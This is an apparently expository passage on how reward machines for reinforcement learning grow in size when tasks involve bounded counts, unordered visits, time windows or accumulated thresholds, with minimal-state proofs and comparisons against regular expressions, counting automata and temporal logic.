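# State explosion in reward machines that encode bounded counts and parameters

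## What is a reward machine, and what must its states remember?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies the rewards for a reinforcement-learning agent. It suits tasks where the value of an action depends on what happened earlier. For example, delivering coffee is rewarded only if someone ordered it, and arriving at the office is rewarded only if the agent has the coffee. At each step the machine reads which notable events just occurred, moves from one internal state to another and outputs a reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea.

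A reward machine's only memory is its current state, so if the reward depends on how many times something has happened, each possible number needs its own state. This is manageable for small tasks, but some tasks that can be described in one line of English need machines with millions of states, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the task's description or the number of its parts. This growth is called state explosion. How much it matters depends on whether an agent has to learn from the machine, a program has to infer it from examples, or a person has to read it.

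### Why some rewards depend on the past

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state *s* of its environment at each time step and chooses an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A run of steps from start to finish is an episode. The agent seeks a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that earns the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

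The standard methods assume the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, relies on this directly. It keeps a table that estimates the reward still to come for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for that pair part of the way towards *r* + γ max *q*(*s′*, *a′*), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

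In one example task, a courier moves around a grid of 100 squares. One square is a hatch that gives out a parcel each time the courier steps onto it, and another is the depot. The courier earns a reward of 1 for collecting exactly three parcels and then going to the depot. Collecting a fourth parcel or going to the depot early ends the episode with no reward. The courier observes only its own square, and the hatch looks the same after every visit. Next to the depot, the courier should enter if it has three parcels and stay out if it has two, but a policy based only on the current square cannot do both.

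The problem is older than reward machines. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove discussed a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it first, perhaps within the last *k* steps. They proposed adding to the state whatever part of the history the reward depends on, so that the standard methods work again. They noted that finding a good way to do this by hand takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small.

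### Labels, traces and the machine itself

A reward machine reads a set of named events at each step instead of the whole state of the environment. Its designer picks a finite set *P* of possible events, here "parcel" and "depot", and supplies a labelling function *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that returns the events true at a given step. The returned set, which may be empty, is the step's label. The sequence of labels in one episode, together with any rewards, is a trace. Designers have usually written the labelling function by hand. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) instead uses a model that recognises events in images for the labelling, and a language model to write the reward machine from a plain English description of the task.

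The definition in general use comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a longer treatment of the 2018 proposal. A reward machine over *P* consists of:

- a finite set *U* of states, one of which, *u*₀, is the start state
- a finite set *F* of terminal states, which end the episode
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current state and the current label and gives the next state
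- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

Strictly, this is a "simple" reward machine. The general version, which counting tasks do not need, outputs a reward function in each state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

The courier's machine has four live states, numbered by the parcels collected so far, and two terminal states, "done" and "failed". The start state is 0. Each cell below gives the next state and the reward. The courier cannot reach the hatch and the depot in the same step, so the label containing both events never occurs.

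| Current state | Label: nothing | Label: parcel | Label: depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, reward 0 | 1, reward 0 | failed, reward 0 |
| 1 | 1, reward 0 | 2, reward 0 | failed, reward 0 |
| 2 | 2, reward 0 | 3, reward 0 | failed, reward 0 |
| 3 | 3, reward 0 | failed, reward 0 | done, reward 1 |

Here is a successful episode of eight steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
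| Label | nothing | parcel | nothing | parcel | nothing | parcel | nothing | depot |
| State afterwards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | done |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the courier had gone to the depot at step 5, the machine would have moved from state 2 to "failed" and the reward would have been 0. The two cases share the label "depot" and differ only in the machine's state.

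The states record the number of parcels and whether the episode is over. They do not record the courier's route or how long each parcel took, because no future reward depends on these. States 2 and 3 must stay separate because a visit to the depot gives a reward of 0 after two parcels and 1 after three. No reward can follow "done" or "failed", so merging them would not change the rewards. Keeping both adds one state but shows a reader how the episode ended. Parac and Ardon likewise allow for separate accepting and rejecting states.

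### Making the reward depend on the present again

The agent can now treat the pair (square, machine state) as its state. The set of all such pairs is the product state space. With 100 squares and six machine states it has 600 members. If *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, then in the product

*p′*(⟨*s′*, *u′*⟩ | ⟨*s*, *u*⟩, *a*) = *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and 0 otherwise.

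This holds for every live machine state *u*. The environment's transitions are unchanged, and the machine's state updates deterministically. The reward depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states and what happens in the current step, so any standard algorithm applies. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that a policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so solving the product instead loses nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's role as holding enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one.

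The agent can also learn more from each step than plain Q-learning does. Suppose the courier has one parcel and steps onto the hatch. Plain Q-learning updates only the entry for that square, that action and machine state 1. But the courier would have landed on the same square whatever the count, and the machine's table gives the transitions from the other states: from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to "failed". The agent can therefore update its values for all four live states from one real step, and the extra updates are called counterfactual updates. In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues kept a separate value function for each machine state. Their three example tasks had machines with four, four and five states, so every step in the environment updated 13 functions. The later version feeds the extra experiences to a single learner, which is equivalent when using tabular Q-learning.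 It still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. At each step it makes one update per live machine state, while plain Q-learning makes one in total.

### Two variants, and the need for a ceiling

Two changes to the courier's task make the memory problem harder. In the first, there are *k* kinds of parcel, each with its own hatch, and the order calls for an exact number of each kind, such as three letters and two boxes. The machine's state then has to hold *k* counts at once.

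In the other, the courier must visit *n* named rooms, in any order, before going to the depot. A courier who has seen two rooms out of three still needs to know which one is left, so the state has to hold the set of rooms visited so far. This is necessary because the order is free. One of the 2018 examples, a patrol through locations A, B, C and D in a fixed sequence, needs only four states, because the courier's place in the sequence determines where it must go next. In *Lecture 2* of a course that covers reward machines, Alechina and Logan give an example with free order, in which an agent fetches coffee and mail and takes them to an office. Their machine has to distinguish four situations (neither item, coffee only, mail only, both) before it reaches success or failure. That is manageable for two items, but the number of states grows much faster in *k* and *n* than in the plain courier's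 *N*.

All these tasks have an upper limit, and a finite machine can always count up to a fixed limit. A counter that stops at *N* has *N* + 1 possible values, and each can have its own state. Replacing a counter or variable with states in this way is called unrolling. It requires a finite set of values, such as the whole numbers up to a limit. *Dense-choice Counter Machines revisited* (2009) contrasts a bounded integer counter, which fits into a machine's states, with a bounded counter that can take any value in between, which has infinitely many values and does not fit. To unroll a limit on litres of fuel, the amounts would therefore need to be rounded first. A finite machine cannot count without a limit. For the task "A *N* times, then B *N* times", *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that a reward machine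 exists for each single *N* but no one machine covers every *N*.

A reward machine can count the courier's three parcels, or even three million, and the only issue is the machine's size. Both papers by Toro Icarte and colleagues list counting among the things that a reward machine cannot express, but this refers to counting without a limit.

### Three ways to measure size

The most common measure of a reward machine's size is its number of states. The courier's machine has six, or *N* + 3 for an order of *N* parcels. Papers differ slightly in which states they count. The 2018 definition had no terminal states, so the task of fetching coffee without breaking any decorations took four ordinary states, two of them for episodes that were in effect over. Under the later definition, the same task has two ordinary states, and the terminal states are listed separately. These conventions change the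 count by only a few states and don't affect exponential growth.

One can also count edges, the arrows in a drawing of the machine. The courier's machine has twelve, one for each cell of the table. Gruber and Holzer (2014), in *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back*, note that in a complete deterministic machine the number of transitions is the number of states times the number of input symbols, so counting them adds nothing new. In a reward machine, each input symbol is a label, which can be any subset of the events. Twenty rooms and a depot make 21 events, which gives 2²¹ possible labels, about two million, at every state. In practice, authors don't list these labels. They put a logical formula on each edge, such as "office reached and no decoration broken", which covers every label that satisfies it. A count of edges with formulas can be far smaller than a count of table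 entries, so a comparison between two machines has to use the same kind of count for both.

The remaining measure is the number of symbols in the written description, which depends on the notation. "Collect exactly 3 parcels, then go to the depot" is a complete description of the courier's task. Changing the 3 to 1,000 adds four characters, including the comma, but the machine grows from six states to 1,003 and from twelve edges to 3,003. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a notation with counters, which can keep the count outside the machine's states. The study of succinctness compares how short a description of the same thing can be in different notations. *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* (Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith, 2023) surveys what theorists know about succinctness for finite automata and related models.

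The choice of measure has practical consequences even within one paper. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that tabular counterfactual learning makes one update per machine state at every step. Their hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each move from one machine state to another, makes one update per edge. The number of updates doesn't depend on the length of the English sentence in either method.

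## How many states does a bounded count, an object or a threshold need?

The courier's machine has one live state for every number of parcels from 0 to *N*. A short proof shows that no design can use fewer. The same proof gives the exact minimum for every other task a reward machine can express, so a designer can work out in advance whether a task needs a few dozen states or a few million.

### Why some histories need separate states

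A history is the sequence of labels seen so far in an episode, and a future is the sequence still to come. Two histories are distinguishable if some future could follow either of them and would earn different rewards after each. In the courier's task, a history with two parcels collected is distinguishable from one with three, because a visit to the depot then earns different rewards. Histories with three parcels collected are not distinguishable if they differ only in how quickly the courier collected them.

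Suppose a machine is in the same state after two distinguishable histories. Its next state and reward depend only on its current state and the next label, so any given future produces the same rewards after both histories. The task requires different rewards for some future, so the machine is wrong after at least one of the histories. A correct machine therefore needs a separate state for each history in any set where every pair is distinguishable.

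The machine never needs more states than that. Put two histories in the same class when no future distinguishes them, and one state per class is enough. When the machine has read a history *h* and the label σ arrives, it moves to the class of *h*σ (*h* followed by σ) and outputs the reward that the task gives at that point. For this to work, the reward and the next class must be the same for every history in a class. If *h* and *h′* are in the same class, σ earns the same reward after both, because σ by itself is a possible future. *h*σ and *h′*σ are also in the same class, because if some future *w* distinguished them, σ followed by *w* would distinguish *h* from *h′*.

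The minimal machine therefore has exactly one state per class. If there are infinitely many classes, as with "A *N* times, then B *N* times" when *N* has no limit, no reward machine exists. The argument adapts the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata that only accept or reject their input. The minimum number of states depends only on the rewards, so a machine compiled from a logical formula cannot be smaller, however short the formula is.

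The definition ignores futures that the environment never produces, which can make the machine much smaller. Suppose the depot's door opens only when the courier has three parcels, and the hatch shuts after the third. Then "depot" never follows only two parcels, and no fourth parcel appears. A machine with a single live state that gives a reward of 1 at the depot is correct in every episode that can happen, because the door and hatch already enforce the count.

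Impossible futures also make the minimal machine harder to find. Histories *a* and *b* may be compatible, and so may *b* and *c*, while *a* and *c* are distinguishable by a future that cannot follow *b*. The designer can then merge *b* with *a* or with *c* but not with both. Finding the best set of merges is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The lower bound still holds if each pair of histories is distinguishable by a future that can follow both. The counts below cover only live states, which exclude "done" and "failed", and assume that the environment can produce the named events in any order, unless the text says otherwise.

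### One count and several counts

For a single count, the machine needs *N* + 1 live states because every two counts from 0 to *N* are distinguishable. If *i* < *j* ≤ *N*, the future "*N* − *j* more parcels, then the depot" distinguishes *i* from *j*. A courier who had *j* parcels arrives with *N* and earns 1, while a courier who had *i* arrives with too few and earns nothing.

The number of states is linear in *N*, so doubling the order roughly doubles the machine. However, it is exponential in the number of digits, because a number with *d* digits can be as large as 10^*d* − 1. An order for 999,999 parcels, a six-digit number, needs a million live states. Even one counter therefore meets the definition of state explosion, though an order of 30 parcels causes no problem in practice.

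Some tasks that seem to require a full count need far fewer states. A reward machine that gives a bonus for every tenth parcel needs only ten states, however long the episode lasts. The next bonus is three parcels away after 7 parcels and also after 3,417, so the same later events earn the same rewards and one state can represent both counts.

Suppose now that the order calls for exactly *N* parcels of each of *k* kinds, and that one too many of any kind ends the episode. The machine needs (*N* + 1)^*k* live states, because any two different lists of counts need different states. If the agent collects exactly the parcels missing from the first list and then goes to the depot, it earns 1. Starting from the second list, the same actions leave it with too many or too few of at least one kind, so it earns nothing. With *N* = 9 and *k* = 6, the machine needs 1,000,000 live states. Adding a seventh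 kind would multiply this by ten, while raising *N* from 9 to 10 would give 1,771,561. If the limits differ between kinds, the number of live states is the product of each limit plus one, so an order for three letters and two boxes needs 4 × 3 = 12.

The exponent appears only because the courier can mix the kinds and each count matters separately. If the order is for 54 parcels of any kind, only the total matters, so *kN* + 1 = 55 states are enough. The number is also 55 if the courier has to collect all nine parcels of the first kind, then all nine of the second, and so on, because the courier's place in the sequence determines every count.

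### Mail and coffee in the office

Bester and colleagues tested a task with linked counts, in which an agent must collect all the mail in an office, make one coffee for each item of mail, and deliver everything. The episode ends in failure if the agent makes the wrong number of coffees or deliveries, or breaks a decoration. Their counting automaton has two counters and three non-terminal states, one each for collecting, making coffee and delivering, and its size doesn't depend on the amount of mail. An ordinary reward machine needs a limit *N* on the mail. Theirs had one state for each combination of automaton state and counter values, and they needed a program to generate it.

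They describe the growth as an explosion, but it is quadratic in *N*. Suppose that each item of mail, each coffee and each delivery is one event, so that a successful trace has *n* of each, in that order, for some *n* up to *N*. The minimal machine then needs:

- *N* + 1 states while the agent collects mail, one for each number of items
- *N*(*N* − 1)/2 states while the agent has made some but not all of the coffees, because both the number of items and the number of coffees affect what must follow
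- *N* states after the last coffee, when only the number of deliveries left matters.

The total number of live states is (*N* + 1)(*N* + 2)/2, which gives 10 for three items of mail, 66 for ten and 5,151 for a hundred. In the 2024 thesis version of the work, Bester and colleagues plot the size of their reward machine for limits up to 100, on a scale labelled up to 10,000. This fits quadratic growth, since a machine that doubled with each extra item would have passed 10³⁰ states.

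The reward machine for a task with one counter grows even more slowly. In another of the paper's examples, the agent must see the letter A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as it saw A. If A appears at most *N* times, the reward machine needs *N* + 1 states to count up and *N* to count down.

The thesis also gives a general method for unrolling. If an episode lasts at most *H* steps, and no step adds more than *c* to a counter, then no counter can exceed Γ = *cH*. Replacing *k* counters with states multiplies the number of states by (Γ + 1)^*k*, which is exponential in *k*. For the office automaton, with a 100-step episode and counters that rise by one at a time, this gives 3 × 101² = 30,603 live states.

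That figure is the number of states that one construction produces, and it can be far more than the minimum. With at most three items of mail, as in the thesis's learning experiment, ten live states are enough. Bester and colleagues state as a theorem that the reward machine always has more states than the automaton it copies, but their proof covers only the machine that this construction produces. If the automaton never changes its counters, a designer can delete them and get a reward machine with the same number of states.

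### Objects in any order

In the task of visiting *n* rooms in any order before going to the depot, the machine needs a separate live state for each of the 2^*n* sets of rooms the agent may have visited. If two sets differ, some room *r* is in one and missing from the other. Visiting every room except *r* and then going to the depot earns 1 in the first case and nothing in the second, so the two sets cannot share a state. Five rooms need 32 live states and twenty need 1,048,576.

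*FORM* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that moves around a grid with coloured checkpoints, and one of its tasks is to visit all the yellow ones. The part of the machine that tracks these visits has one state for each set of yellow checkpoints already visited. The paper draws it with four states for two yellow checkpoints, and with eight states and twelve arrows for three. For *n* checkpoints there are 2^*n* states and *n* × 2^(*n*−1) arrows, since each checkpoint is still unvisited in half of the states. Later experiments use four and six yellow checkpoints, for which an ordinary reward machine would need 16 and 64 of these states. *FORM* avoids drawing them by allowing an edge condition that means "all yellow checkpoints visited".

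Visiting any one blue checkpoint needs far fewer states than visiting all of them. The machine only records whether the agent has reached one, so extra checkpoints add alternatives to an edge and no states. If the courier must visit at least *m* different rooms out of *n*, the machine has to store which rooms the courier has visited, since a second visit to the same room doesn't count. Once the courier has visited *m* rooms, it no longer matters which ones, so the machine needs one state for each set of fewer than *m* rooms, plus one for *m* or more. For any three rooms out of twenty, the total is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1 = 212, compared with more than a million for all twenty.

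Ardon and colleagues write that the size of reward machines "typically grows exponentially" as tasks become more complex. It does grow exponentially with the number of objects that an agent may visit in any order, but when stages must follow one another, their state counts only add. The longest task in the paper is to visit any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones, then checkpoint 7, then the goal. With two yellow checkpoints, the ordinary reward machine for this task has two more states than the compact version. Visiting ten checkpoints in any order before a goal takes 1,024 live states. If five of them are yellow and must come before the five blue ones, the number falls to 32 + 31 = 63, and a completely fixed order needs 11.

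### Remembering the order as well

If the reward depends on the order in which the courier visited the rooms, sets are not enough. Suppose that the depot pays a different amount for each complete order. Any two partial visits that differ in their rooms or in their order are then distinguishable, and the number of live states is the number of ordered lists of distinct rooms, including the empty list:

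1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) + … + *n*!

For five rooms this is 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326, compared with 32 sets. For ten rooms it is 9,864,101, compared with 1,024 sets. The sum is close to 2.718 × *n*!, which grows faster than any exponential with a fixed base.

Some machines store the order of events even though the rewards do not depend on it. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) generates reward machines with planning software. The planner works with abstract actions such as "get wood", each with conditions and effects, and finds partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only where it matters. Earlier methods built a machine from one plan, whereas this one combines all the partial-order plans for a goal, so the agent can follow whichever suits its position. Each state of the machine, apart from the goal, is the whole sequence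 of situations the plan has passed through.

In their example, the agent builds a bridge, either from wood and iron at a factory or from wood and grass at a toolshed. The construction gives nine states: the start, three with one material, four with two materials in a particular order, and the goal. The order in which the agent collects either pair doesn't affect future rewards, so merging the two orders of each pair leaves seven states. With *n* materials instead of two, storing the order increases the number of states from 2^*n* to the factorial sum above.

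An even smaller machine is possible if the bridge event occurs only when the agent holds the right materials. Varricchione and colleagues' machine gives a reward of −1 at every step until the bridge is built and 0 at the last step, whichever route the agent takes. One live state and a goal state would produce the same rewards. The other states let the agent track its progress. Varricchione and colleagues want this because machines generated from abstract formulas may hide the structure of the task, which they see as a weakness. A designer may therefore have good reasons to use more states than the minimum.

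The number of partial-order plans can be exponential in the number of abstract actions. Varricchione and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because planners usually work with few actions. Each of their three tasks had only two or three partial-order plans.

A reward machine has to track the order of symbols when the agent must reproduce that order. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, use a task that shows the agent ten symbols, one at a time, from an alphabet of four. The agent must then repeat them in reverse. The screen looks the same after a right answer as after a wrong one, so the label can't be used to tell them apart. They prove that a machine with the right expected rewards must be in a different state for each sequence when the display ends. That requires 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576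 states for that moment alone, and in general *v*^*k* for *k* symbols from an alphabet of *v*. Their code stores the machine's current state as a short sequence of symbols instead of listing all the states.

### Recent steps and long episodes

Tasks about time can need very few states or very many, and their wording can be misleading about which. For the robot that earns a reward for coffee only if someone requested it within the last *k* steps, the machine needs to track only the time since the latest request, because earlier requests expire sooner. This gives *k* + 1 cases, including "no recent request".

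Now suppose that a delivery earns a reward only if someone made a request exactly *n* steps earlier. Each step may or may not contain a request, so there are 2^*n* possible records of the last *n* steps. The machine needs a separate state for each record, because if two records differ at some step, the robot can wait until that step is exactly *n* steps back and then deliver, which earns a reward in one case and nothing in the other. For *n* = 20 the machine needs 1,048,576 states. The number of states grows exponentially in *n* and doubly exponentially in the number of digits in *n*.

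If requests always come at least *n* steps apart, the record contains at most one of them and the number of states falls to *n* + 1. Without that spacing, a machine whose reward at each step is the number of requests in the last *n* steps, including the current one, needs 2^(*n*−1) states, because it must track when each request will drop out of the window. Requiring the same event at *n* steps in a row takes only *n* live states, because a single miss resets the count to zero.

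A reward machine can need more states as episodes get longer, even when the environment is tiny. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove this with an environment that has only three states, which are a hidden coin showing heads, a hidden coin showing tails, and the end of the episode. At each step the agent can either peek, which shows the correct side with a fixed probability *q* of more than one half, or guess, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. The machine's input includes only what the agent sees, which doesn't reveal whether a guess was right. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore require only that the machine's rewards match the true ones on average under every policy.

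After *k* peeks that all show heads, the probability of heads is

*q*^*k* / (*q*^*k* + (1 − *q*)^*k*).

For *q* = 0.8 this is 0.80 after one peek, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. The machine must give a reward of exactly this amount for a guess of heads, or its average reward would be wrong for the policy that peeks *k* times and then guesses. The amount rises with every peek, so each value of *k* needs its own state. A machine for episodes of up to *H* steps therefore has at least *H* − 1 states, and no finite machine is enough if episodes can be any length. This is the same distinguishability argument as before, applied to expected rewards instead of actual ones.

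The bound and the true minimum are both linear in *H*. The probability depends only on how many more heads than tails the agent has seen. This difference lies between −*H* and *H*, so 2*H* + 1 live states suffice. Lengthening the episode adds far fewer states here than in the task with requests *n* steps earlier.

### Thresholds on readings and on totals

A threshold on a current reading requires no extra states. Suppose the courier earns a bonus for reaching the depot while the temperature is below 5 degrees. The labelling function takes the current step as input, so it can compare the temperature with the threshold and add the event "cold" to the label, and the machine has nothing extra to store. The same is true of any calculation, however complicated, that uses only the current state, the action and the next state.

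A threshold on an accumulated amount needs as many states as a count. The labelling function can report how much fuel the courier used in this step, but not the total since the start. If fuel comes in whole units and the limit is *B*, the machine needs a live state for each total from 0 to *B*. Any two totals *a* < *b* need separate states because using *B* − *a* more units and then reaching the depot stays within the limit after *a* but exceeds it after *b*. A deadline works the same way, with steps as the units.

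The number of states depends as much on the size of the units as on the limit. If every trip uses a multiple of 50 units and the limit is 1,000, only 21 totals can occur. If amounts are rounded, a limit of 10 litres needs 101 live states at a precision of 0.1 litres and 1,001 at 0.01, and each further decimal place multiplies the number by about ten. If the precision is too coarse, however, the machine may not detect when the limit is exceeded. For example, if the courier uses 0.004 litres per step and the labelling function rounds each step to the nearest 0.01, the recorded total stays at zero.

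Several thresholds on the same total need no more states than the highest one alone, because the machine already stores every total below it. For thresholds on separate totals, such as fuel, distance and damage, the numbers of states multiply, as they do for counts of separate kinds of parcel.

Some conditions on past readings can be tracked without a running total. Tracking whether the temperature has ever gone above 30 degrees takes two states. Tracking the highest of *m* temperature bands reached so far takes *m* states, however long the episode is.

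A designer can sometimes move a total out of the machine. If the environment's state includes the vehicle's fuel gauge, the labelling function can use the reading to output "over the limit", and the machine needs no states for fuel. But the environment then has a separate state for each gauge reading, so the product state space is as large as it would have been with the total in the machine.

### What extra events add

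With *p* events there are 2^*p* possible labels, so adding an event that never affects the reward doubles the full transition table but doesn't change the minimal number of states.

In the task of visiting all rooms, each new room also doubles the number of states. With twenty rooms and a depot, the full table has 2²⁰ × 2²¹ entries, about 2.2 trillion. Most can never occur because the courier is in only one place at a time. That leaves 22 labels (one for each room, one for the depot and the empty label) and about 23 million entries. Nested thresholds shrink the table similarly. Ten thresholds on one temperature add ten events but allow only eleven combinations, because a reading above 30 degrees is also above 20.

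Unrolling counters increases the size of the transition table as well as the number of states. Bester and colleagues' automaton checks only whether each counter is zero, so its table has 2^*k* entries for each combination of state and label. After unrolling, that number becomes (Γ + 1)^*k*. Both are exponential in the number of counters, but the size of the counting automaton's table does not depend on the counters' maximum value.

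The table below gives the minimum number of live states for the main cases.

| What the reward depends on | Live states | Example | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count up to *N* | *N* + 1 | *N* = 999: 1,000 | Linear in *N*, exponential in the digits of *N* |
| *k* separate counts up to *N* | (*N* + 1)^*k* | *N* = 9, *k* = 6: 1,000,000 | Exponential in *k*, polynomial in *N* for fixed *k* |
| A total of *kN* over *k* kinds | *kN* + 1 | *N* = 9, *k* = 6: 55 | Linear in *k* and in *N* |
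| Equal numbers of mail, coffees and deliveries, up to *N* | (*N* + 1)(*N* + 2)/2 | *N* = 100: 5,151 | Quadratic in *N*, exponential in its digits |
| *n* rooms in a fixed order, then the depot | *n* + 1 | *n* = 20: 21 | Linear in *n* |
| *n* rooms in any order, then the depot | 2^*n* | *n* = 20: 1,048,576 | Exponential in *n* |
| *n* rooms, with a different reward for each order | About 2.718 × *n*! | *n* = 5: 326 | Faster than exponential in *n* |
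| A sequence of *k* symbols from an alphabet of *v* | At least *v*^*k* | *v* = 4, *k* = 10: 1,048,576 | Exponential in *k* |
| Whether an event occurred within the last *n* steps | *n* + 1 | *n* = 20: 21 | Linear in *n* |
| Whether an event occurred exactly *n* steps ago | 2^*n* | *n* = 20: 1,048,576 | Exponential in *n*, doubly exponential in its digits |
| A threshold on a present reading | 1 | Temperature below 5 degrees | None |
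| An accumulated total up to *B*, in units of *g* | *B*/*g* + 1 | 10 litres in units of 0.01: 1,001 | Linear in *B*/*g*, exponential in the decimal places |
| An extra event that never affects the reward | No change | 21 events: about 2 million labels | Labels exponential in the number of events |

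## How much shorter can the same task be written in another notation?

The count in an order for 999,999 parcels takes six digits to write, but a reward machine for that order needs a million live states. Results on succinctness show how large such gaps between notations can get. One notation is exponentially more succinct than another if, for some family of tasks, the shortest description in the second grows exponentially with the length of the description in the first. This is a worst-case comparison, so one such family is enough to establish it, and many other tasks may have descriptions of about the same length in both notations.

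Most of these results concern automata that accept or reject a trace instead of giving rewards. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) works like a reward machine, with one current state and one next state for each label, but has accepting states in place of rewards. Any DFA can be turned into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the DFA accepts the trace so far, and 0 otherwise. Reward machines can need fewer states because they attach rewards to transitions, but with only two possible rewards this saves at most about half the states. Exponential lower bounds for DFAs therefore hold for reward machines too.

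A machine is sometimes the shorter description. *Succinctness of the Complement and Intersection of Regular Expressions* (Gelade and Neven, 2008) builds on an older example with *n* locations and a separate event for each trip from one location to another. A trace is valid if each trip starts where the last one ended. A DFA needs about one state per location, but a regular expression that uses only sequence, choice and unlimited repetition needs at least 2^(*n*−1) symbols, which is 524,288 for 20 locations.

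### Regular expressions that count

Many software tools add counted repetition to regular expressions, so that `a{1000}` means a thousand *a*'s in a row. Holík, Lengál and colleagues (2019), in *Succinct Determinisation of Counting Automata via Sphere Construction*, point out that counting shortens expressions but cannot express anything new. They mention limits as high as 10 million in real XML schemas, which are rules for the structure of documents. The expression `a{10000000}` has 11 characters, while a DFA for it needs more than ten million states. As in the courier's task, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of digits.

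Some counting expressions add a further exponential increase in the number of states. The running example in Holík and colleagues' paper describes words that end with an *a* followed by exactly *k* more symbols. For *k* = 20 the expression is `.*a.{20}`, where the dot stands for any symbol and the star for any number of repetitions.

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) needs only 22 states for this. An NFA can have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a word if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. This one starts in a waiting state, where it can stay on any symbol. On an *a* it can also move to state 0, and each further symbol moves it up by one until it reaches state 20, the accepting state. The waiting state and states 0 to 20 make 22.

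A DFA has only one possible move for each letter in a given state, so it has to track every count at once. Each *a* starts a new count, often before the earlier ones have finished, and the word could end when any of them reaches 20. The table below shows the counts for *k* = 2 on the word *aabab*.

| Symbol | a | a | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts running afterwards | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 |
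| Accepts the word so far | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Any combination of the counts 0, 1 and 2 can be running, which gives 2³ = 8 sets. Each set needs its own state because the same later symbols lead to acceptance at different times for different sets. For *k* = 20 the minimal DFA has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 states. A reward machine needs half as many, the same number as for the task where coffee is requested exactly 20 steps before a delivery. As in that task, the explosion disappears if the counts never overlap.

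### Unrolling a counter at the wrong moment

A counting automaton is a finite automaton with bounded counters that its transitions can test and change. It needs two states and one counter for the expression above, whatever the value of *k*. It waits in the first state, and on an *a* it can move to the second state and set the counter to 0. Each symbol it reads there adds 1 to the counter. It accepts if it ends in the second state with the counter at *k*.

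This automaton is nondeterministic, but a reward machine has to be deterministic. The naive conversion unrolls the counter, then applies the subset construction, which creates one deterministic state for each set of nondeterministic states the automaton could be in. For *k* = 20, unrolling turns the two states and the counter into 22 states. The waiting state belongs to every set and each of the other 21 may be in or out, so the subset construction gives 2²¹ states. For *k* = 1,000, the counts are 1,002 and 2¹⁰⁰¹, a number with 302 digits. The number of states after unrolling grows exponentially with the number of digits in *k*. The subset construction is exponential in *k* itself, so the final number of states is doubly exponential in the number of digits.

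Holík and colleagues avoid this by keeping the counters when they make the automaton deterministic. After the word *aab* the counts 1 and 2 are running, after *aabb* the counts 2 and 3, and so on. The naive method creates a separate state for each of these pairs, whereas their algorithm creates one state with two counters that increase together. They also have a faster version for expressions that repeat a single symbol or a choice of single symbols, such as `[ab]{10}` but not `(ab){10}`. Over 95% of the expressions in their datasets were of this kind. The faster version's worst-case complexity is polynomial in the counter's limit, while the naive method's is exponential.

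The new automaton has a shorter written description, but it still has at least 2²¹ configurations for *k* = 20 because it must distinguish the same histories.

### Temporal logic

A designer can also write a task as a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does. These two are enough to define F φ, "eventually φ", and G φ, "always φ". The formula F(coffee ∧ X F office) describes fetching coffee and later reaching the office.

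LTLf cannot express everything that a reward machine can. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026), which presents a method for building temporal rules into neural networks, notes that LTLf covers only the "star-free" part of what finite machines can describe. This excludes counting in cycles, so the bonus for every tenth parcel cannot be written as an LTLf formula over the same events.

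When LTLf can express a task, the formula can be far shorter than the machine. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) state the standard upper bounds in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*. An LTLf formula has an equivalent NFA of size at most exponential in the formula's length, and an equivalent DFA of size at most doubly exponential.

De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, prove that reward machines cannot always avoid the second exponential. In their example, an agent performs sequences of actions and marks the end of each with an event *e*. Later it receives a command *c*, and it earns a reward if it then repeats any of its earlier sequences of *n* actions.

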